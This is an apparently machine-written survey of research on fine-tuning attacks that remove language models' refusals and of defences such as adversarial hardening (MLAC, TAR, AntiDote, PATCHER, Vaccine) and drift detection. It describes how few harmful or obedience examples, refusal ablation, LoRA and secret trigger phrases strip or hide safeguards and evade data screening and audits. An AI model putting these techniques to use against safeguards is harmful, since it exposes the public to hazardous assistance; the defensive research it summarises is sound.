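# Adversarial training and drift detection as protection against fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour

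## How fine-tuning removes safety behaviour, and who can do it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. Developers train most of these models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Further training can remove this safety behaviour, on purpose or by accident.

Adversarial training and drift detection are two defences against fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour. Adversarial training here means the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks in advance and trains the model to withstand them, producing a hardened model. Drift detection means someone compares a changed model with a stored safe version, the reference checkpoint, and steps in when the change looks dangerous. How much either defence can achieve depends on who does the further training and who controls the model in the meantime.

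### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

The weights of a model, also called its parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and determine how the model behaves. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and the model gets most of its knowledge from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller dataset, usually pairs of a request and a desired answer. At each step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired answers more probable. After many steps, the original weights Φ₀ have become Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the total change.

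Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs much less, because it freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model uses W₀ + BA in place of W₀. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file of trained weights from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can use LoRA to reduce memory and storage in the same way.

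### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for answers that human raters consider safe. Neither method is designed to remove knowledge the model learned earlier.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much of that knowledge survives. They removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama-3 chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other was refusal ablation, which involves no training and edits the weights to cancel a direction in the model's internal activity that is linked to refusal. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and the stripped ones with up to 95%. Removing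 the safeguards barely changed accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Refusal training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge, so people can get more hazardous information from a larger model once the refusals are gone.

Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping it close to the original on harmless text. A model without the hazardous knowledge would be of little use to an attacker even if its refusals failed. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning deletes the knowledge or only hides it more deeply than refusal training does.

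### From ten examples to 138 fine-tuned models

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) made it widely known that fine-tuning can easily remove refusals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, which cost less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share graded most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released, ten examples and five weight updates raised the share from 0.3% to 50%.

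Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Qi and colleagues suggested that the new training might make the model forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness.

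In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the first idea on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after LoRA fine-tuning on general instruction data, and to between 54% and 84% after full fine-tuning.

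They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. The separation changed a few tokens (words or pieces of words) later, just before the answer begins. There, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the versions that still refused. So the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction no longer led to a refusal. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, and on requests from unfamiliar sources some of the separation at the last word of the request was lost too. Still, the result fits what Dombrowski and colleagues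 found about knowledge, that fine-tuning changes a thin layer of behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities in place.

The kind of data mattered. Alpaca weakened refusals in every dense model that Cao and colleagues tried, while school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions almost never did. It would be unwise to rely on such data being harmless, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on GSM8K in models including Llama-3.1-8B, for which Cao and colleagues had measured no more than 1.4% harmful compliance.

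### How much of the accidental damage is avoidable

Differences in training settings may explain part of such disagreements. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poorly chosen settings cause much of the loss of safety behaviour from fine-tuning on harmless data. They varied the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update), the batch size (the number of examples in each batch), and the number of batches added up before each update. They also trained for longer where gentler settings slowed learning.

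After an ordinary fine-tuning run on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 15.96% of harmful requests. The best training settings reduced this to 4.62% without hurting the model's score for following instructions. Keeping a running average of the weights during training, which holds the model nearer to its starting point, lowered the rate to 2.70%. Smaller models from other families had higher rates after ordinary runs, and their rates fell by more percentage points. Better settings alone cut the rate from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3.

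This is good news for people who fine-tune in good faith, but it has limits. The headline figures measure safety crudely, by counting an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. When given jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, the retuned Llama model still gave unsafe answers 48.85% of the time, compared with 57.50% after the ordinary run. Some of that weakness may predate the fine-tuning. None of the models had more than about 7 billion weights. Cao and colleagues reported higher numbers, but these do not contradict the finding because they used fixed recipes and did not search for gentler ones. Kim and colleagues also observed that unsafe answers became more common the further the weights had moved, and drift detection depends on this relationship.

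### Three situations

The first case is a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service transcripts and weakens the refusals without noticing. Cooperative measures have a good chance of working here because nobody wants the damage. The company or its provider can choose gentler training settings, mix examples of refusals into the data, and test the model again before release. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, which helps but does not restore the model's original behaviour. Drift detection is also easiest in this case because no one is trying to evade it. Cao and colleagues found that their frozen probe could rank the fine-tuned versions of one model by how far refusal had weakened, without generating any answers. If the company downloaded the model and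 trained it on its own machines, the developer has no part in the process, but the company can run the same checks itself.

An attacker can use hosted fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour. The customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights. The attacker therefore controls little besides the data; with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, customers could set only the number of training passes through their data. The provider can screen the data, restrict the training settings, inspect the trained model and refuse to serve it.

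Screening the fine-tuning data is weak protection on its own. OpenAI's filter at the time flagged none of the 100 harmful examples in one of Qi and colleagues' attacks. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all of them, but it passed a different set of ten examples that trained the model to be obedient and contained nothing harmful. Fine-tuning on that set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data with no harmful content cut open models' safety scores by over 60% on average and also weakened the safety of closed commercial models.

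Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of plain test requests, but to 63.3% when a secret phrase followed the request. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model. This is the best argument for examining the weights as well as the data and the answers. Controlling the training settings also helps. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the obedience examples, the model gave unsafe answers 45.77% of the time with ordinary settings and never with the best settings.

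An attacker who holds the weights is much harder to stop. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a closed one might be stolen. The attacker chooses the data, the settings and the number of attempts, and can restart from the original file whenever one fails. Content filters and access rules don't stop someone who runs the model on their own machine. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they act, and only those the developer applies before release still work here. Defences that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards need a defender who controls the process.

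Hardening remains when a model is copied because it is a property of the weights. Its realistic aim is to make an attack require more data, computing time and skill. Drift detection does not carry over to copies, because it needs a reference checkpoint, access to the changed weights, and a person with the power to act on an alarm. A website that distributes modified models could compare uploads with the originals, but it would not see a copy that an attacker keeps private.

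### How researchers measure the damage

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers after an attack. The rate depends on how researchers decide which answers are unsafe. Some search for refusal phrases and others use a second model to classify each answer, so rates from different papers are often not comparable.

Counting every answer that is not a refusal tends to flatter the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack on GPT-4 with a reported success rate of 43%, which consisted of translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their alternative, the StrongREJECT score, is

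score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a judge model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does empty rambling. An answer that rates 0.5 for specificity and 1 for being convincing scores 0.75. Souly and colleagues checked the measure against human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average on the same scale, and StrongREJECT by 0.01.

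WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests a model's knowledge rather than its willingness to help. Dombrowski and colleagues took their biology test from it. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), the public version has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to weapons work, since publishing the dangerous material itself would defeat the benchmark's purpose. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

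A good unlearning method should lower a model's accuracy on WMDP towards 25% without changing its other abilities. Researchers check those other abilities with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, or its harder successor MMLU-Pro. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows the usual pattern of training on a "forget set" of hazardous documents and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then reporting accuracy on both tests.

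Judging an attack also requires measuring the model's general ability, because fine-tuning can damage it. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that maximised Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score alone, its MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. The resulting model scored as harmful but would have been of little use to a criminal. Hossain and colleagues therefore count only attacks in which the model loses at most a tenth of its MMLU-Pro accuracy. Under that rule, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no added defence averaged a StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Defences need the same check, because a model that can no longer answer anything will also look safe.

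Removing a model's safeguards can also make it less capable, but defenders should not rely on this. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning away the safeguards typically made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but the loss shrank as models grew, and refusal ablation caused almost none. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found a similar trend for jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, lost 30 to 40% of its performance when jailbroken. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost between 0 and 25%, depending on the test.

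## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks

To harden a model, the developer fine-tunes a copy of it on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective. After many rounds, the attack should fail or at least take much longer.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training of this kind for open-weight models. A released model saves an attacker data and computing time because it has already learned a great deal. Henderson and colleagues wanted a model that offers no such saving on a chosen harmful task but stays useful for other work. For an attacker with n training examples, they defined the saving as

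saving(n) = (best score starting from the released model) − (best score starting from random weights)

"Best" means the attacker tries many fine-tuning settings and keeps the most successful one. If the saving is zero or negative, fine-tuning the model gives the attacker no advantage over training one from scratch.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. All training lowers a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model does on some task. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. MLAC's inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then changes the original weights θ to lower

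L_desired(θ) − (1/K) · [L_harmful(θ₁) + … + L_harmful(θ_K)]

where θ₁ to θ_K are the weights after each step of the simulated attack. Lowering the first term keeps the model good at the desired task. Because of the minus sign, lowering the rest of the expression raises the attacker's loss. MLAC also improves the simulated attacker as training goes on, by tuning its learning rate and its output layer, so that the model faces a competent opponent.

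Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They tried to keep the model useful for identifying each person's profession while blocking its use for identifying gender, which stood in for a government's attempt to pick out members of a group. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, they let an attacker try 50 fine-tuning configurations. The attacker did hardly better than if it had started from random weights, whatever the size of the dataset. An older method that removes gender information without simulating fine-tuning made no difference once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to hold off attackers who trained for up to 1,000.

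The experiment blocked only one task in one tiny classifier, and the developer had to name that task in advance and collect data for it. Henderson and colleagues also noted that an attacker could get around the protection by resetting parts of the network, though this would discard some of the expensive original training.

### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show why simulating an attack gives information that testing the model does not. Suppose the model's output is the product w₁·w₂, an output of 0 is safe, and an output of 1 is harmful. The attacker fine-tunes with the loss ½(w₁·w₂ − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step makes these two changes at once:

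w₁ ← w₁ + 0.1 · (1 − w₁·w₂) · w₂

w₂ ← w₂ + 0.1 · (1 − w₁·w₂) · w₁

The table compares an attack on a model with weights (1, 0) and the same attack on a model with weights (0.01, 0).

| | Weights start at (1, 0) | Weights start at (0.01, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's loss before the attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output after 6 steps | 0.51 | 0.00007 |
| Output after 40 steps | 1.00 | 0.05 |
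| Steps until the output passes 0.5 | 6 | 56 |
| Distance the weights have moved by then | 0.48 | 1.04 |

The two models' outputs are indistinguishable before the attack, but the models respond to it differently because the change in each weight is proportional to the other weight. The first step adds 0.1 to w₂ when w₁ is 1, but only 0.001 when w₁ is 0.01. With the smaller w₁, the sum of the weights then grows by roughly 10% per step, so the output stays close to zero for a long time before it climbs quickly.

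A developer who simulated a six-step attack on both models would prefer (0.01, 0). Hardening applies the same criterion gradually, by moving the weights towards points from which the simulated attack makes little progress.

The attack on (0.01, 0) still succeeds, and a learning rate of 0.5 would cut the steps needed from 56 to 13. Real defences have a similar limitation. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen of them, and each assumes an attacker with limited means. The slower route also moves the weights about twice as far, which could make the attack easier to notice for someone who measures drift.

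### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to a modern chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). A revised paper with the same title (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. TAR is mainly meant to make unlearning last, but a second version of the method protects refusals.

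TAR begins with an initial safeguard that need not resist fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method called Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to every token and trains the model to align its internal activity on hazardous text with those vectors, which scrambles the information there. At the same time, the model gets ordinary language training on harmless text to preserve its other abilities. For refusals, the initial safeguard is the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already has.

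The second stage is the adversarial training. One round goes as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps with one of the simulated attacks.
2. At several points along the way, for example every fourth step, measure a safety loss on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on, and compute its gradient.
3. Average these gradients and discard the copy.
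4. Compute the gradient of a second loss, the retain loss, on harmless text at the original weights.
5. Update the original weights using a weighted sum of the two gradients.

The knowledge versions of TAR repeat this for 750 rounds and the refusal version for 100. Stopping at several points along one attack saves a lot of computing, because each stop counts as a separate, shorter attack. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six attackers, one for each combination of three training data arrangements and two learning rates.

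Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over the attacks in the training set. L_TR is the safety loss, measured on the hazardous text D_TR, and L_retain is the retain loss, measured on the harmless text D_retain. The two λ values weight these losses, and for biology they were 4 and 1. Ordinary safety training would use θ in place of attack(θ).

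The retain loss is

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

where x is a piece of harmless text. L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The other term measures how far the model's internal activity on x, written h_θ(x), has moved from what it was before the adversarial training began, written h₀(x). In the 2024 experiments, leaving out this second term lowered the hardened model's general knowledge score from 54.9% to 49.6%.

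Computing the exact gradient of the safety loss would be very expensive. A small change to the original weights alters the first step of the attack, which alters the second, and so on for 64 steps, and the exact calculation has to follow all these effects back to the start. TAR uses a shortcut from earlier work on meta-learning (training a model with its later training in mind). It writes the attacked weights as

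attack(θ) = θ + Δ

and treats the total change Δ as if it did not depend on θ. The gradient measured at the attacked weights then applies directly to the original ones. This is a first-order approximation, because it ignores how the attack itself would change if it started somewhere else.

The two-weight model shows the effect of the shortcut. Let the safety loss be ½(w₁·w₂)². The six-step attack on (1, 0) ends at about (1.09, 0.47), where the gradient of this loss is about (0.24, 0.56). The developer subtracts a small multiple of that gradient from the original weights (1, 0). This reduces w₁, which slows future attacks, but it also pushes w₂ below zero, which disturbs the output of a model that was already safe. In TAR, the retain loss limits such side effects on harmless text.

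### Why TAR maximises entropy

MLAC raises the attacker's loss. For a language model, this is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training to maximise it can become unstable. The model also ended up with a very high attacker's loss for the first few steps of each simulated attack but a low one for the rest, so the attacker was delayed by only a few steps.

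They chose to maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. If there are only four tokens, a model that gives each one 25% has the highest possible entropy, 1.39, and its cross-entropy is also 1.39, whichever token is correct. A model that puts 97% on a wrong token and 1% on each of the others has a cross-entropy of 4.6 but an entropy of only 0.17. Maximising cross-entropy would favour this confidently wrong model, even though confident errors can reveal the right answer. Henderson and colleagues had run into the same problem with their yes-or-no task, where a model that is always wrong becomes useful as soon as the attacker swaps the labels, so they added a correction to the simulated attacker.

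High entropy after an attack means the attacker's training has not yet made the model favour any particular answer. When TAR maximised entropy, the simulated attacker's loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the attacker's loss flat at a high level, not just raising its starting value.

Training curves support this explanation but do not prove it. The lack of an upper limit on cross-entropy cannot fully explain the attacker's recovery, because the paper's comparison capped the loss and the attacker still recovered after the early steps. The paper's attempt to adapt MLAC to Llama-3-8B is further evidence for entropy. Without a cap, the training diverged. With one, the model scored 50.6% on hazardous biology after attacks, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and lost more general knowledge. That comparison does not isolate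 the effect of the loss, since the two methods may differ in other ways.

To train refusals, TAR uses as its safety loss the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. After each simulated attack, this loss is low if the model still assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

### TAR's results

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their hardened models by fine-tuning them in many ways, then measured accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. They compared TAR with several unlearning methods, including RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP. The table gives the results for biology.

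| | 2024 preprint | 2025 conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 |
| Usual length of an attack | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| WMDP biology after attack, TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| WMDP biology after attack, RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |
| WMDP biology, no defence | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), original model | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), TAR before attack | 54.9% | 54.7% |

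Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning in the abstract of their preprint, but only hundreds in the conference version. Between the two versions, outside researchers found weaknesses, which Tamirisa and colleagues traced to two mistakes. First, a bug had made the test attacks present their data in orders that the model had already seen during hardening. After they fixed it, the attacker's loss still stayed high for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the outcome varied from run to run. Second, their supposedly harmless dataset contained some hazardous material, so they had trained the model to retain it, which left the model open to attack through prompts.

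Results varied widely around the 35.2% average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model's accuracy at 30% or below, close to guessing. These included attacks with hazardous biology text that the developers had kept out of the hardening process, so the defence carried over to new data. The other eight attacks brought accuracy to between 43% and 68%. They trained the model differently from the simulated attacks: some used a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), some used a much lower learning rate or a different schedule for varying it, and two used LoRA.

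The two LoRA attacks reached 68% and 62%, compared with 70.5% for a model with no defence. An attacker who has the weights can keep trying, so the worst result is more informative than the average. The simulated attacks used in TAR all changed every weight, so the model was never trained against LoRA. In the preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was not robust to attacks of this type and suggested that future work could easily fix this.

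Earlier versions of TAR failed against attacks that mix training on harmless and hazardous text. Adding one such attack to the simulated set lowered the model's accuracy after two longer attacks of the same kind from 58.7% to 29.7%, and its average accuracy across all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness, but they have to find it first, and they cannot patch a model that people have already downloaded.

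Tamirisa and colleagues also trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. The real attacker's loss stayed high for longer when the simulated attacks had been longer. The team settled on 64 steps as a compromise between protection and the amount of computation, and ran the training on eight large graphics processors.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With the initial safeguard but no adversarial training, accuracy on hazardous biology was 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% after them. With adversarial training but no initial safeguard, accuracy was 47.3% before and 35.5% after. So nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning came from adversarial training, and the initial safeguard mattered mainly for how the model behaves on release. The preprint had reported 46.9% after the attacks without the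 initial safeguard, which suggested that the safeguard contributed more to resistance.

Models trained with TAR lose a lot of general ability. The biology version lost 12.6 percentage points on MMLU, the chemistry version 11.7 and the cybersecurity version 7.5. TAR did reduce average accuracy after attack, which was 27.1% for chemistry and 28.6% for cybersecurity, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for undefended models. A milder setting may be a better trade-off. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave the safety loss a weight of 1 instead of 4, the biology version lost only 4.8 points on MMLU, and its accuracy after attack was 39.9%.

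When TAR resists an attack, the attacked model usually loses much of its general knowledge too. This makes the model less useful to the attacker, but the same loss could affect an innocent user whose data happens to contain text from the blocked field. Users whose data contains no such text seem to be safe. Fine-tuning the biology version on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

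The refusal version achieved much less. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful conversations in five ways, then gave it jailbreak prompts. The average attack success rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the hardened model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary one, with a success rate of 31.4% against 14.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, also fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The 8.6-point improvement after fine-tuning hardly makes up for the model being less safe and less useful when released.

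### AntiDote and its learned attacker

TAR takes a lot of compute because it fine-tunes a copy of the model in every round, and it protects against some attacks better than others because it trains against only a short list of them. In *AntiDote* (AAAI 2026), Sanyal, Ray and Mandal tried to solve both problems by training a second neural network to act as the attacker.

This second network is a hypernetwork, meaning that it outputs weights for another network. It takes the main model's internal activity on a harmful request as input and produces a LoRA patch that should make the model comply. Producing a patch takes a single pass through the hypernetwork, whereas TAR needs 64 steps of fine-tuning. The gradient can also flow through the patch, so AntiDote does not need to treat the attack as a fixed change.

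Training alternates between the two networks. First the main model stays fixed while the hypernetwork learns to produce more damaging patches. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed while the main model learns to resist them. The main model's safety loss is

L_safe = −E[ log σ( log p(safe answer) − log p(harmful answer) ) ]

where p is the probability that the patched model gives to an answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the patched model comes to prefer the safe answer. The hypernetwork trains on the same expression with the two answers swapped.

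A separate loss preserves the model's usefulness. It is computed on the model without the patch, to keep learning to be helpful separate from learning to resist attacks. It rewards good answers to ordinary questions and penalises the model for departing from the original model's predictions. Sanyal and colleagues train only a LoRA addition to the main model, which keeps memory use low. They ran all their experiments on three GPUs.

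The AntiDote paper tested its defence on ten models with between 0.6 billion and 27 billion weights. The attack fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% harmless data, and the paper measured the share of unsafe answers afterwards. It compared AntiDote with ordinary safety fine-tuning, TAR, and Booster, a defence that uses less compute and simulates a single attack step.

| Unsafe answers after the attack | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
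|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 28.5% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.8% | 30.4% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2% | 33.0% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

AntiDote beat TAR by a wide margin on all ten models. It led Booster by only roughly 2 to 4 percentage points on eight models and by almost nothing on the other two. Its accuracy on the harmless task was about the same as that of the other methods or slightly higher. When the harmless part of the data consisted of school mathematics problems, 8.8% of answers were unsafe with AntiDote, compared with 6.5% with Booster.

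Sanyal and colleagues also ran 52 attacks that included jailbreak prompts, manipulation of the model's internal activity and direct changes to its weights. AntiDote did well against most of them. TAR and Booster did slightly better than AntiDote against some prompts that bury a harmful request in harmless instructions or present it as hypothetical. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that such prompts make the model's internal activity, which the hypernetwork takes as input, look normal.

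These results are encouraging but do not show that AntiDote would stop a determined attacker. The fine-tuning attack seems to have been mild, since even models with ordinary safety fine-tuning gave unsafe answers less than half the time. The hypernetwork also generates a new patch for each request, whereas a real attacker makes one change to the weights that must work for all requests. A model that resists these patches may not resist a long run of ordinary fine-tuning, particularly one that changes every weight.

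### Longer simulated attacks at lower cost

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) keeps real fine-tuning as the simulated attack and makes it longer. The method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps with the loss

½ · L_safe(θ + δ) + ½ · L_safe(θ)

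where L_safe measures how badly the model predicts safe answers to harmful requests. The first half teaches the model to refuse even with the attack added to its weights, and the second half teaches it to refuse without the attack. Then PATCHER simulates a new attack, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

Reusing each attack makes the longer simulation practical. TAR runs 48,000 steps of simulated attack to make 750 updates to the model, while PATCHER runs 4,500 to make 15,000. The steps differ in size, but in a direct comparison on the same small model, PATCHER took 2.25 hours and 44 gigabytes of memory, and TAR took 2.5 hours and 71 gigabytes.

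The paper includes a mathematical argument for longer simulated attacks. Both TAR and PATCHER use an approximate gradient, and its relative error is at most about

η · [ M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train) ]

Here η is the learning rate, T_test is the length of the real attack and T_train is the length of the simulated one. M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the gradients of the harmful and safe losses change as the weights move, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second term shrinks as the length of the simulated attack approaches that of the real one. The first term comes from the first-order approximation and remains even when the lengths match. The argument assumes a small learning rate and an attacker who uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation, so it doesn't cover attackers who change either.

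The main test of PATCHER used Qwen2.5-1.5B and a 2,000-step attack that changed all the weights, with 200 harmful examples mixed into 800 mathematics problems. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 18.2% for PATCHER and 56.0% for ordinary safety training. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps greatly improved protection, but lengthening it further helped little. Refreshing the simulated attack every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 lowered the success rate to 8.8%.

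In that main test, the attacker's harmful examples came from the same collection as those in the simulated attacks. With harmful examples from a second collection, the attack's success rate on AdvBench was 37.1% for PATCHER and 70.4% for ordinary safety training. With a third collection, the two rates were close, at 71.4% and 76.1%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all three cases, with success rates above 90%.

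## Cheaper substitutes for a simulated attack

TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps before each update to the original. Vaccine, Booster and SEAM replace that run with a few extra gradient calculations. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity, Booster takes a single harmful training step, and SEAM trains the model so that harmful training also damages its general abilities.

Vaccine and Booster are designed for hosted fine-tuning, where a provider hardens a model once and then trains it on many customers' data. SEAM assumes an attacker who has the model's weights.

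### Vaccine

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, began by measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on sentences from film reviews mixed with harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests and answers. They recorded the model's embeddings on the refusal examples before and after this fine-tuning. The more harmful data the mixture contained, the further the embeddings moved and the more often the model gave unsafe answers. They called this movement harmful embedding drift.

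Any change in the weights can cause such drift. If a layer computes W·x and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output moves by ΔW·x. The provider cannot know ΔW in advance, so Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing when the outputs move in the most damaging direction. It looks for the weights w that solve

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε) ]

where L is the loss on refusals when a disturbance ε is added to the layers' outputs, and ρ limits the total size of the disturbance. Each training step goes as follows:

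1. Run a batch of harmful requests with refusals through the model, and compute the gradient g_l of the loss with respect to the output of each layer l.
2. Set the disturbance for each layer to ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together.
3. Run the same batch again with ε_l added to each layer's output.
4. Compute the gradient of this second loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

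Step 2 only approximates the worst disturbance. For small disturbances, the loss rises by about the sum of ε_l · g_l over all layers, which for a given total size is largest when ε points along the gradient. The direction of the disturbance matters. At one setting, Vaccine left 49.0% of answers unsafe after an attack and had 93.6% accuracy on the film reviews, compared with 56.0% and 73.8% for random noise.

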